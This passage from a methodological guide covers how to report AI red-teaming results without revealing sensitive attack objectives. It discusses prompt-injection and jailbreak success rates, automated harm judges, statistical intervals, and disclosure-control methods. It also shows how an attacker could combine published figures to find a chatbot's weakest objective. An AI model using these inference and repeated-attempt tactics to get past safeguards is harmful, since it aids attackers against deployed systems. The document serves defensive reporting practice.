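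The competition's prizes may also have affected the mix. Some of the $171,800 in prize money rewarded the number of successful attacks, which gave participants a reason to concentrate on whatever was working. This would raise a pooled rate, whereas testers who stop once they have proved a weakness lower it.

A publisher with sensitive objectives can report direct and indirect attacks separately, as this table does, at very little risk. The split shows how the attacker reached the agent without naming the target, and in this table it explains more of the variation in success rates than the four categories do. The table doesn't give a rate for each scenario, so readers can't calculate the equal-weighted mean or find the worst rate. The paper prints several scenarios in full, so the broad categories probably weren't meant to conceal anything.

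### What counts as an attempt

The same competition produced about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, a rate of 3.4% per attempt. The paper's 12.7% figure is successes divided by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. If both figures count the same successes, the average session contained between three and four attempts. The paper also reports a "behaviour success rate", the share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded at least once, which was 100% for every model.

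Dziemian and colleagues state their unit more clearly. Participants in their competition had 271,588 chats with the agents and, after seeing the replies, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of chats. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per chat. Most of the difference between their 3.2% and the earlier competition's 12.7% could come from the unit, and the scenarios, models and rules for success had also changed, so the two figures don't show that agents became four times as safe in a year.

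Repeated attempts raise the rate further. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With 25 attempts, the shop's success rates would rise from 1% to 22% for P and R, from 2% to 40% for Q, and to almost 100% for S. The equal-weighted mean would rise from 11% to 46%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a wording that fails once may fail every time, so the actual increase could be much smaller.

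Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two measures. A new attack appeared to succeed on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new attack was in effect credited with a success if any of 392 replies to a request was harmful, while the older one had only a single reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

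Merging can hide the same mistake within a single row. If the shop counted each message as an attempt for Objective P but each whole conversation as an attempt for Objective S, the average of the two success rates would have no clear meaning. The shop should convert both rates to the same unit or keep the objectives separate, and state the unit beside each rate.

### What counts as a success

Even when researchers agree on a unit, someone has to decide which replies were harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the decision to an AI model.

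They then gave identical replies to eight automated judges that reflect common practice. For the same 520 replies from Llama 3, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. The choice of judge also changed which model appeared more vulnerable. One judge rated the older Llama 2 more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, although this gap could be due to chance. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. The human annotator found little difference between the two models.

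Merging categories can hide the reasons for the disagreement. The judge with the low figure for Llama 3 missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human found, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation. The judge with the high figure counted as successes 34 replies that the human did not. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. If a publisher merged misinformation and weapons under "Harmful content", readers could not tell which part of the rate to distrust.

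Some disagreements are about what success means. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what the request asked from producing something that could cause harm. Their written rule applies the first test to weapons and hacking, where a reply succeeds if it agrees and gives steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. It applies the second to fake news stories, so an obvious joke fails. The rule is reasonable, but a merged category that covers both subjects contains two definitions of success.

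The choice of cutoff can affect a success rate as much as the choice of definition. When one judge scored replies for harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. Another judge's success rate barely changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were at the extremes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

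expected measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. An objective with a true success rate of 40% would then appear to have a rate of 37%, which is close enough. One with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 2.9%, and most of its apparent successes would be false alarms. Human checks are therefore most important for low rates.

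A judge can also apply a rule correctly to requests that were never very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests in a category called "Political Activities", where an earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. They found that only one answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven cases were borderline and two were plainly allowed. They could check this because the earlier study had published the requests, which a general label would hide.

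Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, choose a judge that fits it and check the judge against human labels. They also ask researchers to report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and suggest including results from a second judge when comparing models. A publisher can do nearly all of this without revealing a specific label, although it may have to leave a blank where the objective appears in the judge's instructions. Wan and colleagues' human labels came from one person, and they tested two old models on one set of requests, so their percentages are better evidence that judges disagree than of how much they disagree elsewhere.

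### What to print beside a general label

For its four merged objectives, the shop could print this row:

| General label | Objectives merged | Attempts | Equal-weighted mean | Worst rate for one objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with stealing a bicycle | 4 | 640 | 11% (8% to 15%) | 40% (26% to 55%) |

This format is a recommendation, not an adopted standard. The worst rate appears without its category name, so readers learn that the chatbot has a serious weakness but not where it is. A note below the table can give the unit of attempt and the definition of success. The shop can add the pooled rate if it explains how the testers divided their attempts.

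The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which show how far chance could have moved each figure. The usual formula for a proportion works badly with few attempts or with rates near 0% or 100%, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

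[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 16 successes in 40 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 26% to 55%, almost the same as the usual formula gives. The two differ more for Objective P, with 2 successes in 200. The usual formula gives −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates, while Wilson's gives 0.3% to 3.6%. If none of 40 attempts had succeeded, the usual formula would give 0% to 0%, but the Wilson interval would extend to 9%. A publisher who reports no successes in a small test should print the Wilson upper limit.

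The equal-weighted mean needs another method because it combines four separate proportions. A simple Bayesian approach is to draw a plausible rate for each objective, given its results, and average the four. When this is repeated thousands of times, the middle 95% of the averages fall between about 8% and 15%.

These intervals are calculated as if attempts were independent, so they are too narrow if the attempts are copies of one another. Suppose the 40 attempts on S were ten wordings sent four times each, and four wordings worked every time while the other six never did. The shop would have only ten independent results, and the interval would widen to 17–69%. Bowyer and colleagues find that even the standard correction for such groups is unreliable in small samples, where they favour Bayesian methods.

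The worst rate also tends to look worse than it is, because the publisher picks it after seeing the results. If a publisher tested 20 objectives 40 times each, and every one had a true success rate of 10%, at least one would probably show 20% or more by chance. To allow for this, readers need to know how many objectives were merged. The publisher can also retest the objective that appeared worst and report the new result instead.

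For very small categories, it may be better to give counts alone. One success in two attempts is 50%, but its Wilson interval runs from 9% to 91%. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reran part of its tests with two cases in each of 30 categories. It reported the exact counts with denominators and described them as observed patterns, not precise rankings.

These intervals cover only the objectives the shop tested, so the 11% is not a rate for bicycle theft in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns more broadly that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance.

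### When even an unnamed worst rate is too revealing

The worst rate is the riskiest figure in the row because it describes a single objective. Statistical agencies have a similar problem with maximum values. UK Data Service's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* warns that publishing the highest income in a dataset will probably reveal one person's exact income, and that details such as age or location may then identify the person. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers who use English health records to redact maximums and minimums, except when they are broad facts about the sample, such as the age range of schoolchildren.

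Both organisations also set a minimum number of people that each published figure must cover. UK Data Service assumes ten, and advises checkers to make sure they are counting the right thing, since several supermarket branches may belong to one company. A red-teaming report should count objectives. The shop's 640 attempts would easily meet such a minimum, but they cover only four objectives. These rules protect people's privacy, so there is no particular reason to use ten for labels.

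An attacker can search four objectives quickly. If a thief can guess which four "Help with stealing a bicycle" covers, and reads that one of them works 40% of the time, he can try each three times and have a 78% chance of at least one success on that objective within 12 messages. If the label covered 100 objectives, the same search would take up to 300 messages, and the shop would have a better chance of noticing him. From the mean alone, he could infer that attacks on at least one objective succeed at least 11% of the time, but not that attacks on one succeed far more often than on the rest.

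The shop should therefore withhold the exact worst rate if the weakness is still open and the merged objectives are few and easy to guess. It should do the same if another published detail points to the objective, such as a note in the methods section that testers attempted one objective only 40 times. If the label covers two objectives, readers can also work out the second rate by subtraction.

A band is usually a good substitute for the exact rate. Readers learn nearly as much from "Worst rate: over 25%" as from "40%", because the interval already runs from 26% to 55%. The shop should choose its bands, like its labels, before testing and use them whatever the results. It can publish the exact rate after repairing the weakness.

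For the most serious objectives, even a band may give attackers too much information about a model they can already use. The publisher could state only that at least one objective exceeded its limit for releasing the model without further safeguards, provided that it had published the limit beforehand. But withholding results can also do harm. The *Handbook* gives the example of a clinical trial in which one patient reacts severely to a new drug. Publishing that fact might identify the patient, but could still be right if it led to the drug's withdrawal. Publishing a worst rate may also be right if people are relying on the safeguard that failed and can protect themselves once they know.

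## Checking that readers cannot work out the specific label

The bicycle shop has merged its four objectives into "Help with stealing a bicycle" and decided to withhold the worst rate. Its report gives only the pooled result, 24 successes in 640 attempts. A few months later, its testers publish a companion paper about three of the objectives, leaving out Objective S because it is sensitive. Their total is 8 successes in 600 attempts. Anyone with both documents can subtract one from the other:

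(24 − 8) / (640 − 600) = 16/40 = 40%.

The shop has now published the rate it meant to withhold. If last year's report listed all four objectives under their specific labels, readers can also identify S by checking which one is missing from the paper.

Statisticians call this differencing. The UK Government Analysis Function warns in its guidance that it can happen when two tables use slightly different categories, such as children aged 0 to 4 in one and 0 to 5 in the other. Each table may be safe by itself, so a reviewer who checks them separately will find nothing wrong.

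Rounding gives limited protection. Suppose the shop had printed 4% of 640 attempts and its testers had printed 1% of 600. The first figure means 23 to 28 successes and the second means 3 to 8, so readers could work out that S had 15 to 25 successes in its 40 attempts, a success rate of at least 37.5%.

### Withholding a second figure

Official statisticians deal with subtraction by withholding another figure as well. The UK's foreign ministry, the FCDO, describes this as secondary suppression. If the shop printed a full table of its four objectives, it would have these choices:

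| | Nothing withheld | S withheld | R and S withheld | R and S merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Q | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| R | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 | withheld | 18 of 240, with S |
| S | 16 of 40 | withheld | withheld | 18 of 240, with R |
| Total | 24 of 640 | 24 of 640 | 24 of 640 | 24 of 640 |
| What readers can work out about S | 40% | 40% | 0% to 45% | 0% to 45% |

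The last two columns contain the same information, because readers can subtract P and Q from the total to get 18 of 240. The range of 0% to 45% applies if readers know that the testers made 40 attempts on S.

The same remedy works across two documents. If the testers also leave R out of their companion paper, their total becomes 6 of 400, and subtraction gives only the combined result for R and S.

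The second figure has to be one that readers don't already know. If last year's report gave R a rate of 1%, readers will assume that R accounts for about two of the 18 successes and S for the rest. The NSW Department of Education's *Data suppression standard*, which covers Australian school data, recommends combining the sensitive figure with the next smallest one. For attack objectives, it matters more that the second figure is hard to guess than that it is small.

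This protection can remove a lot of detail. In one example from the Government Analysis Function, a table of benefit claimants has 12 counts by age and type of benefit. Six are 0 or 1, and protecting them means withholding three others. According to the guidance, the result is safe but little useful information remains. Merging the age groups instead keeps more of the table but leaves some low counts exposed.

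### How many things a description fits

Samarati and Sweeney's k-anonymity requires published details to match a minimum number of people. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) defines a release as k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. For a label, k is the number of possible items the published description fits.

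Suppose the city's shops sell 60 kinds of bicycle lock, 12 of them cable locks. "Defeating a bicycle lock" fits all 60, so k is 60. "Opening a cable lock with a hand tool" fits only the cable locks, so k is 12. If the publisher adds in an appendix that the lock cost less than £20, and only three of the cable locks do, k falls to 3. The publisher therefore has to count the items that fit everything it has published about an objective, including details outside the label.

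A high k does not help if all the items share the property the publisher wants to hide. In one of Ganta and colleagues' invented hospital tables, four patients in their thirties from the same area all have cancer. An employer who knows that one of his staff is among them learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out that raising k cannot prevent this, because k-anonymity does not limit how alike the sensitive values are.

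The shop would have the same problem with "Opening a cable lock with Tool R" if Tool R opened all 12 cable locks. A thief would not need to know that the testers had chosen Lock Q, since any of the 12 would do.

The standard response is l-diversity. As *A-COMPASS* (2026) explains, it requires each group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. The shop can't change which locks Tool R opens, but it can use a broader label, such as "defeating a bicycle lock", that also covers locks and tools that don't work together.

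These ideas apply only partly to attack objectives. A statistical agency knows roughly how many people live in an area, but no register lists everything an attacker might try, so a specialist has to estimate k. The possibilities are also not equally likely. If cyclists have complained about Lock Q all year, most readers of "Defeating a bicycle lock" will think of it first, even though the label fits 59 other locks.

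Guesses also matter more for attack labels than for personal data. According to *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, even a correct guess about who someone is does not necessarily disclose personal data, because the guesser can't be certain. But a thief can check 12 guesses by asking the chatbot, so a k of 12 might be enough for a hospital and still be far too low for the shop. It is probably best to use k to prompt the question "What else could this label mean?" and not as a pass mark.

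### Two reports on the same test

Two publishers can each choose a description that is safe on its own, and readers can still work out the specific label by combining them. Ganta and colleagues give the hypothetical example of Alice, who is 28 and has visited two hospitals that both publish anonymised records. Her employer knows her details, which match four records at the first hospital and six at the second. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so her employer learns that she has it.

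The researchers tried this attack on two census databases and found that k-anonymity, l-diversity and a related method were all vulnerable to it. They don't regard this as a flaw in the methods, which were not designed for independent releases about the same people.

Readers could work out the specific lock if the shop hired an outside firm to run the test and both published reports. The shop's description might fit Locks A, C, Q and T, while the firm's fits Locks D, F, Q and V. Each description has a k of 4, but only Lock Q fits both. The shop and the firm can avoid this by exchanging drafts and agreeing on one general label.

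Documented cases of readers recovering a hidden attack objective in this way are hard to find. The 2025 agent competition on Gray Swan's Arena is a harmless example of how much one document can add to another. The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, call one category "Instruction Hierarchy Violations — Information" and give the example of a homework helper that does a student's whole assignment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* apparently describes the same category as "Prohibited Info", and its examples are malicious code, copyrighted content and scams. Nobody was trying to hide these objectives, but if the organisers had chosen the first label to conceal the paper's examples, readers could still have found them in the paper.

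### Coded model names

The same competition also shows what readers can infer about coded models. The organisers code-named all 22 models after stars and constellations, and warned participants that trying to identify them could lead to disqualification. In its summary of the results, Gray Swan (2025) revealed the real names of 15 models and kept seven anonymous "upon lab request". The 15 came from six developers, but the later paper lists eight, adding Google DeepMind and Amazon, so each of those two must have made at least one of the seven. The organisers published this information themselves, so it was not a leak, and it doesn't show which model belongs to which company.

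Exact counts could also let readers work out what a code name stands for. Gray Swan reported 3,160 breaks in 105,618 chats for a model it called Spica. If someone later published the figure of 105,618 chats beside the model's real name, readers could identify Spica. A rate of 3.0% would be much less distinctive.

In May 2024, the UK institute AISI reported on five publicly available models from major labs, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders did not know the models' names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

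The list of candidates was short, though, and AISI had used some public tests, including 83 hacking challenges for high-school students. Anyone could have run these tests on the likely models and looked for the closest match. AISI also used the same colour for each model throughout, so a reader could combine clues about it. For example, the Green model was slightly weaker than the human experts on science questions, completed fewer than 10% of the short agent tasks, and complied with up to 28% of the private harmful questions without any attack. A match would have been suggestive at best, because scores also depend on the version tested and the tools the model can use.

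Using different colours in each section would have made matching harder, but it would have hidden useful connections, such as the fact that Purple beat the experts on some advanced biology questions and was still easy to jailbreak.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, compares two unnamed systems. One of them, "Model B", took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI says its report is not meant to compare particular models or developers, but it says the two systems came out six months apart, which rules out many pairs. "Less than a year apart" would have revealed less, but the six-month gap is part of the finding because it shows how quickly safeguards can improve.

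Codes become weaker when a publisher reuses them. Suppose the shop tests four suppliers' chatbots every year and labels them W, X, Y and Z. In the second year, one supplier has gone out of business and the table has no row for Y. Readers can work out who made Y and look up how badly it did the year before. New random codes each year would prevent this, as long as the shop didn't reprint last year's figures beside them. (GAO assigned its letters at random, but it was reporting a single round of tests.) Changing the codes would stop readers from following one chatbot over time, although the shop could still say that two of the three remaining chatbots had improved.

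Codes for attack objectives have the same weakness. If "Objective 7" falls from 40% to 0% just after the chatbot's developer announces that it has fixed a problem with Lock Q, readers can probably guess what Objective 7 is.

### Reviewing the whole release

A publisher's review should cover everything that a determined reader could put side by side. This checklist applies the methods above to red-teaming reports and is not an adopted standard:

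| Where to look | What it might reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Example prompts | The target, even with its name blanked out | Remove the heading and see whether the objective is still obvious |
| Appendices | Criteria for success, instructions to the judge, attempts per objective | Apply the general label here too |
| Chart data | Exact values or original labels behind the picture | Inspect the file, not just the image |
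| Code repositories | Names of files and variables, and deleted text in the version history | Publish a clean copy without the history |
| Dataset fields | Testers' notes, category codes, the order of the rows | Check every column, including apparently empty ones |
| Earlier drafts | Labels from before the publisher generalised them | Search for old versions, slides and blog posts |
| Partners' reports | A narrower description, or a total for fewer objectives | Exchange drafts and subtract the totals |

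The reviewer can begin by searching all the files for each specific label, its abbreviations and its synonyms. This finds labels left in by mistake but not those that readers could work out by combining clues. To check for these, she can collect on one page, for each general label, every detail the documents give about the objective. She then subtracts any overlapping totals from one another and asks a specialist which specific labels still fit.

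The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of releases so that analysts can check a new table against everything already published. A log for red-team results should also include talks and answers to journalists. It should be as secure as the restricted version, because a complete list of clues is nearly as revealing as the labels.

Readers may have copies of an earlier draft, so fixing it may be impossible. If that draft prints the specific label, the publisher can still use a general one in the final report, but should not assume that the specific label is secret. Changing that row alone would also single it out.

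### Asking a colleague to guess

As with severity ratings, someone other than the writer should test the general labels. The ICO recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone from anonymised data and will search public sources such as press archives, social media, AI chatbots and other organisations' releases. The ICO has had this guidance under review since the law changed in June 2025, but the basic test is easy to adapt to labels.

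For red-teaming labels, the intruder should be a colleague who knows the field but has not worked on the project. She needs permission to see the specific labels, because she may work them out. The publisher first gives her only the general labels and asks for five ranked guesses at the specific label behind each. She then gets the whole planned release and a day to search for other information, after which she guesses again and notes which clues she used. Any chatbot she uses should not send the unpublished report outside the organisation.

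Suppose a colleague testing ten labels identifies one from the wording alone, and four after reading everything. The first label is too narrow or too well known, and needs a broader description. The other three were revealed by other material, perhaps a file name, a figure that can be worked out by subtraction, and a partner's press release. After removing those clues, the publisher needs a different colleague to repeat the test, since the first now knows the answers. An outside tester may also help, because they may know of sources that the staff have missed.

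A correct guess based on a clue in the release is strong evidence of a leak, but failed guesses are only weak evidence that the label is safe. If one colleague tries and fails, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of similar people who would succeed runs from 0% to 79%. Even if ten out of ten fail, the upper limit is still 28%. A public report may have thousands of readers, and only one of them has to work out the label and post it online. If 1,000 people try independently and each has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one succeeds. A test with a handful of colleagues cannot reliably detect an individual chance that small.

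The colleague can use only what is available on the day of the test. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority answers a researcher's requests for statistics on a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, a high-profile event has made people more curious about them, and the press has published more details. The authority could not take back its earlier answers. A publisher should therefore repeat the test before each new release and give the colleague all the earlier releases.

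## Telling readers what was changed

A general label can pass every one of these checks and still mislead an honest reader who doesn't know that the publisher changed it. Someone who sees "Help with stealing a bicycle: 24 of 640" in the shop's report may think that the testers tried a single, rather vague objective 640 times, and that its success rate was 3.75%. The testers actually had four objectives, one of which succeeded 40% of the time. A redaction notice can warn the reader that the label was generalised, and it can do so without naming a lock.

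She needs to know six things:

| What the notice states | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which fields the publisher changed | Thinking that every label is a replacement, or that none is |
| The kind of change | Taking four merged tests for one, or a missing row for a test nobody ran |
| The reason | Taking a trade secret for a danger to the public |
| Who approved it | Assuming that an outsider agreed |
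| Whether a restricted version exists | Assuming that nobody can ever check |
| Whether the conclusions rest on withheld results | Taking the published evidence for all the evidence |

This is a working list. It draws on existing standards, laws and notices, none of which asks for all six.

The kind of change determines what the number beside the label means. If the shop generalised the label, 24 of 640 is the result of the original tests, but if it tested a practice lock instead, the figure comes from different tests. Readers can't tell from "We changed some details for safety" which of these happened.

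The reason given for a change should be specific enough to dispute. "For safety" covers almost any change, including one the shop made to avoid embarrassment. If the shop writes that the original names could help thieves choose a method, a locksmith can object that thieves already know all four.

### METR's notices

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, put a "redaction summary" near the top of three reviews of Anthropic's work in October and November 2026. The reviews cover risks from automated AI research and misaligned models, so they contain no attack-objective labels, but the summaries are good examples of what a short paragraph for readers can include.

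METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the most revealing notice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Without the notice, readers would judge those conclusions by the weaker remaining evidence.

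According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. It may have wanted to avoid this for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two kinds of information the company can't publish: information that could help malicious actors and information that is commercially sensitive. A notice would be easier to judge if it assigned each redaction to one of these two kinds.

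METR also found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A red-teaming report could use the same format, with a row for each group of objectives.

The other two notices are shorter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it describes every redaction important to its conclusions, so a reader has to look for those descriptions in the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

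The review that Anthropic left intact was therefore the one it had the most power over. A reader who knew only about the veto would probably trust that review too little, and a reader who knew only that Anthropic had redacted nothing might not realise that it could have. A notice should state who could make changes and what they changed.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for chemical and biological benchmarks. The eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

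They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing earlier reports. The three lead authors each expanded it independently, then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version, to check whether they interpreted the criteria the same way.

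The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model, and how |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of test items |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people do on the same test |
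| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would overturn the conclusion |

Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that readers would have to find in another paper. The same rule would suit redaction notices, because readers could easily miss a notice on a separate policy page.

A developer can withhold a sensitive detail without losing points if its report confirms that it gave that specific information to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a relevant statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues flag some criteria where this is likely to come up, but a developer can withhold details under the same conditions for other criteria. The acceptable grounds include national security, proprietary methods and anything else that would be inappropriate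 to publish. Because these grounds are broad, the third party is the main protection against abuse.

When a general label is used, the third party could usefully confirm that it is true of every objective it replaces and that the printed counts match the originals. This extends STREAM's rule to a case it doesn't mention. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the first version of STREAM for benchmarks. They caution that meeting its requirements is not sufficient for red teaming, but they expect many of them to carry over.

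STREAM comes closest to general labels in its rule on sample questions. Under this rule, a report should print at least one test item with an answer, and may redact major parts of it if readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the report must also state whether the item is typical of the test. In the invented example, the gaps have descriptions such as "4 REDACTED PROTOCOL STEPS - approx. 600 words", so readers learn what kind of material is missing and how much.

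The example also shows how easily such descriptions can become inconsistent. The question refers to a "REDACTED PATHOGEN", but the answer calls it a "REDACTED VIRAL PATHOGEN", which rules out bacteria. This is harmless in an invented question, but in a real report the publisher should choose one general description and use it everywhere, including in the notice.

### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time.

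| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals are below 28 mainly because some criteria are alternatives. For instance, a test graded by people has different requirements from one graded by a model. A developer that copied the best practice from all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and fully met eight. No report met the other seven. None printed a sample question, gave full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong.

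All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value. As a precaution, two of them scored most tests independently before all three discussed the differences, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object. The reports came out before the standard, so no developer had ignored it. The scores are best read as measuring how far ordinary practice was from STREAM at the time, and developers may have changed their reports since.

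One case study concerns a broad label in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, which gave results for a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions ask for facts or plans, or whether a good answer is a general summary or precise technical detail. A model that can recall facts is much less worrying than one that can plan, so the same score could mean very different things. They suggest that a single redacted example would resolve much of this ambiguity.

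Readers can also miss differences between models if they don't know how a test differs from its usual form. On a virology test, OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later ran the format it recommends, in which a model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when the o3 report appeared, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it. A publisher may therefore need to update a notice when the context changes, even if the report stays the same.

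### AEF-1 and the evaluators who use it

STREAM mostly covers what a report contains, while AEF-1 covers the conditions under which an outside evaluator works. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such evaluators. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies for similar openness about an evaluator's methods, findings, access and terms.

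SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published the principles by which it follows the standard. It may redact, anonymise, restrict or otherwise withhold material that is an information hazard or protected intellectual property. It decides whether material is hazardous by checking a reference list called the BioTIER refusal set, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

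Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction. They may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. This ban should also cover requests to soften a label, because a developer that couldn't remove "Defeating a bicycle lock: 30%" might still ask for "Lock-related assistance: 30%", which would conceal the finding nearly as well.

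SecureBio also reports performance as overall summary statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise their models for them. This is a reasonable motive for printing broad rows, but it is a different motive from protecting the public, and a reader would need a notice to know which one applied.

AEF-1 separately requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities (requirement 5.4). One example is the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, another evaluator. Transluce generally tells the affected developer about a new security vulnerability first, and normally makes it public within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and it may describe a flaw more specifically to developers than to the public. The policy therefore permits a general label in the public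 account, but doesn't require Transluce to mark it as general.

The conflict-of-interest rules are relevant to who approves a change. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its checklist only covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just left the company or are about to join it. In his example, one member of METR's team was discussing a job at Anthropic during the November assessment, and METR could still answer "No". Readers could learn about the job discussions from METR's own disclosures, which are his source, but not from the checklist answer.

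AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and a conscientious evaluator would disclose job talks under it. Bak-Coleman's criticism applies more strongly to evaluators who do only what the checklist requires. He contrasts the checklist with the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A redaction notice could likewise state any ties between the approvers and the developer in the past four years.

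### Canada's guidance

*What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), as part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. It recommends transparency by default but advises withholding datasets with safety-critical contents, findings from adversarial tests that could help malicious actors, and test questions that might end up in a later model's training data.

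Like the Frontier Model Forum, ISED would give different levels of detail to the public, trusted organisations and developers. When evaluators can't publish a dataset, ISED asks them to explain how they created and validated it, and to provide enough metadata, and possibly synthetic examples, for readers to assess the results. For attacks on a model's safeguards, the public description should be too general for readers to infer the technique.

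This is good advice for writing a general label, but ISED doesn't expressly ask evaluators to tell readers they have done so. An evaluator could follow ISED's recommendation to describe its data at a high level and leave readers to assume that the testers' own categories were equally broad.

### The legal rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, and the largest of them to publish a safety framework as well. Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

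Under the Act, a developer that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. "Character" probably covers the kind of material removed, such as a target's name, and "justification" covers the legal ground. The developer does not have to name whoever approved the redaction.

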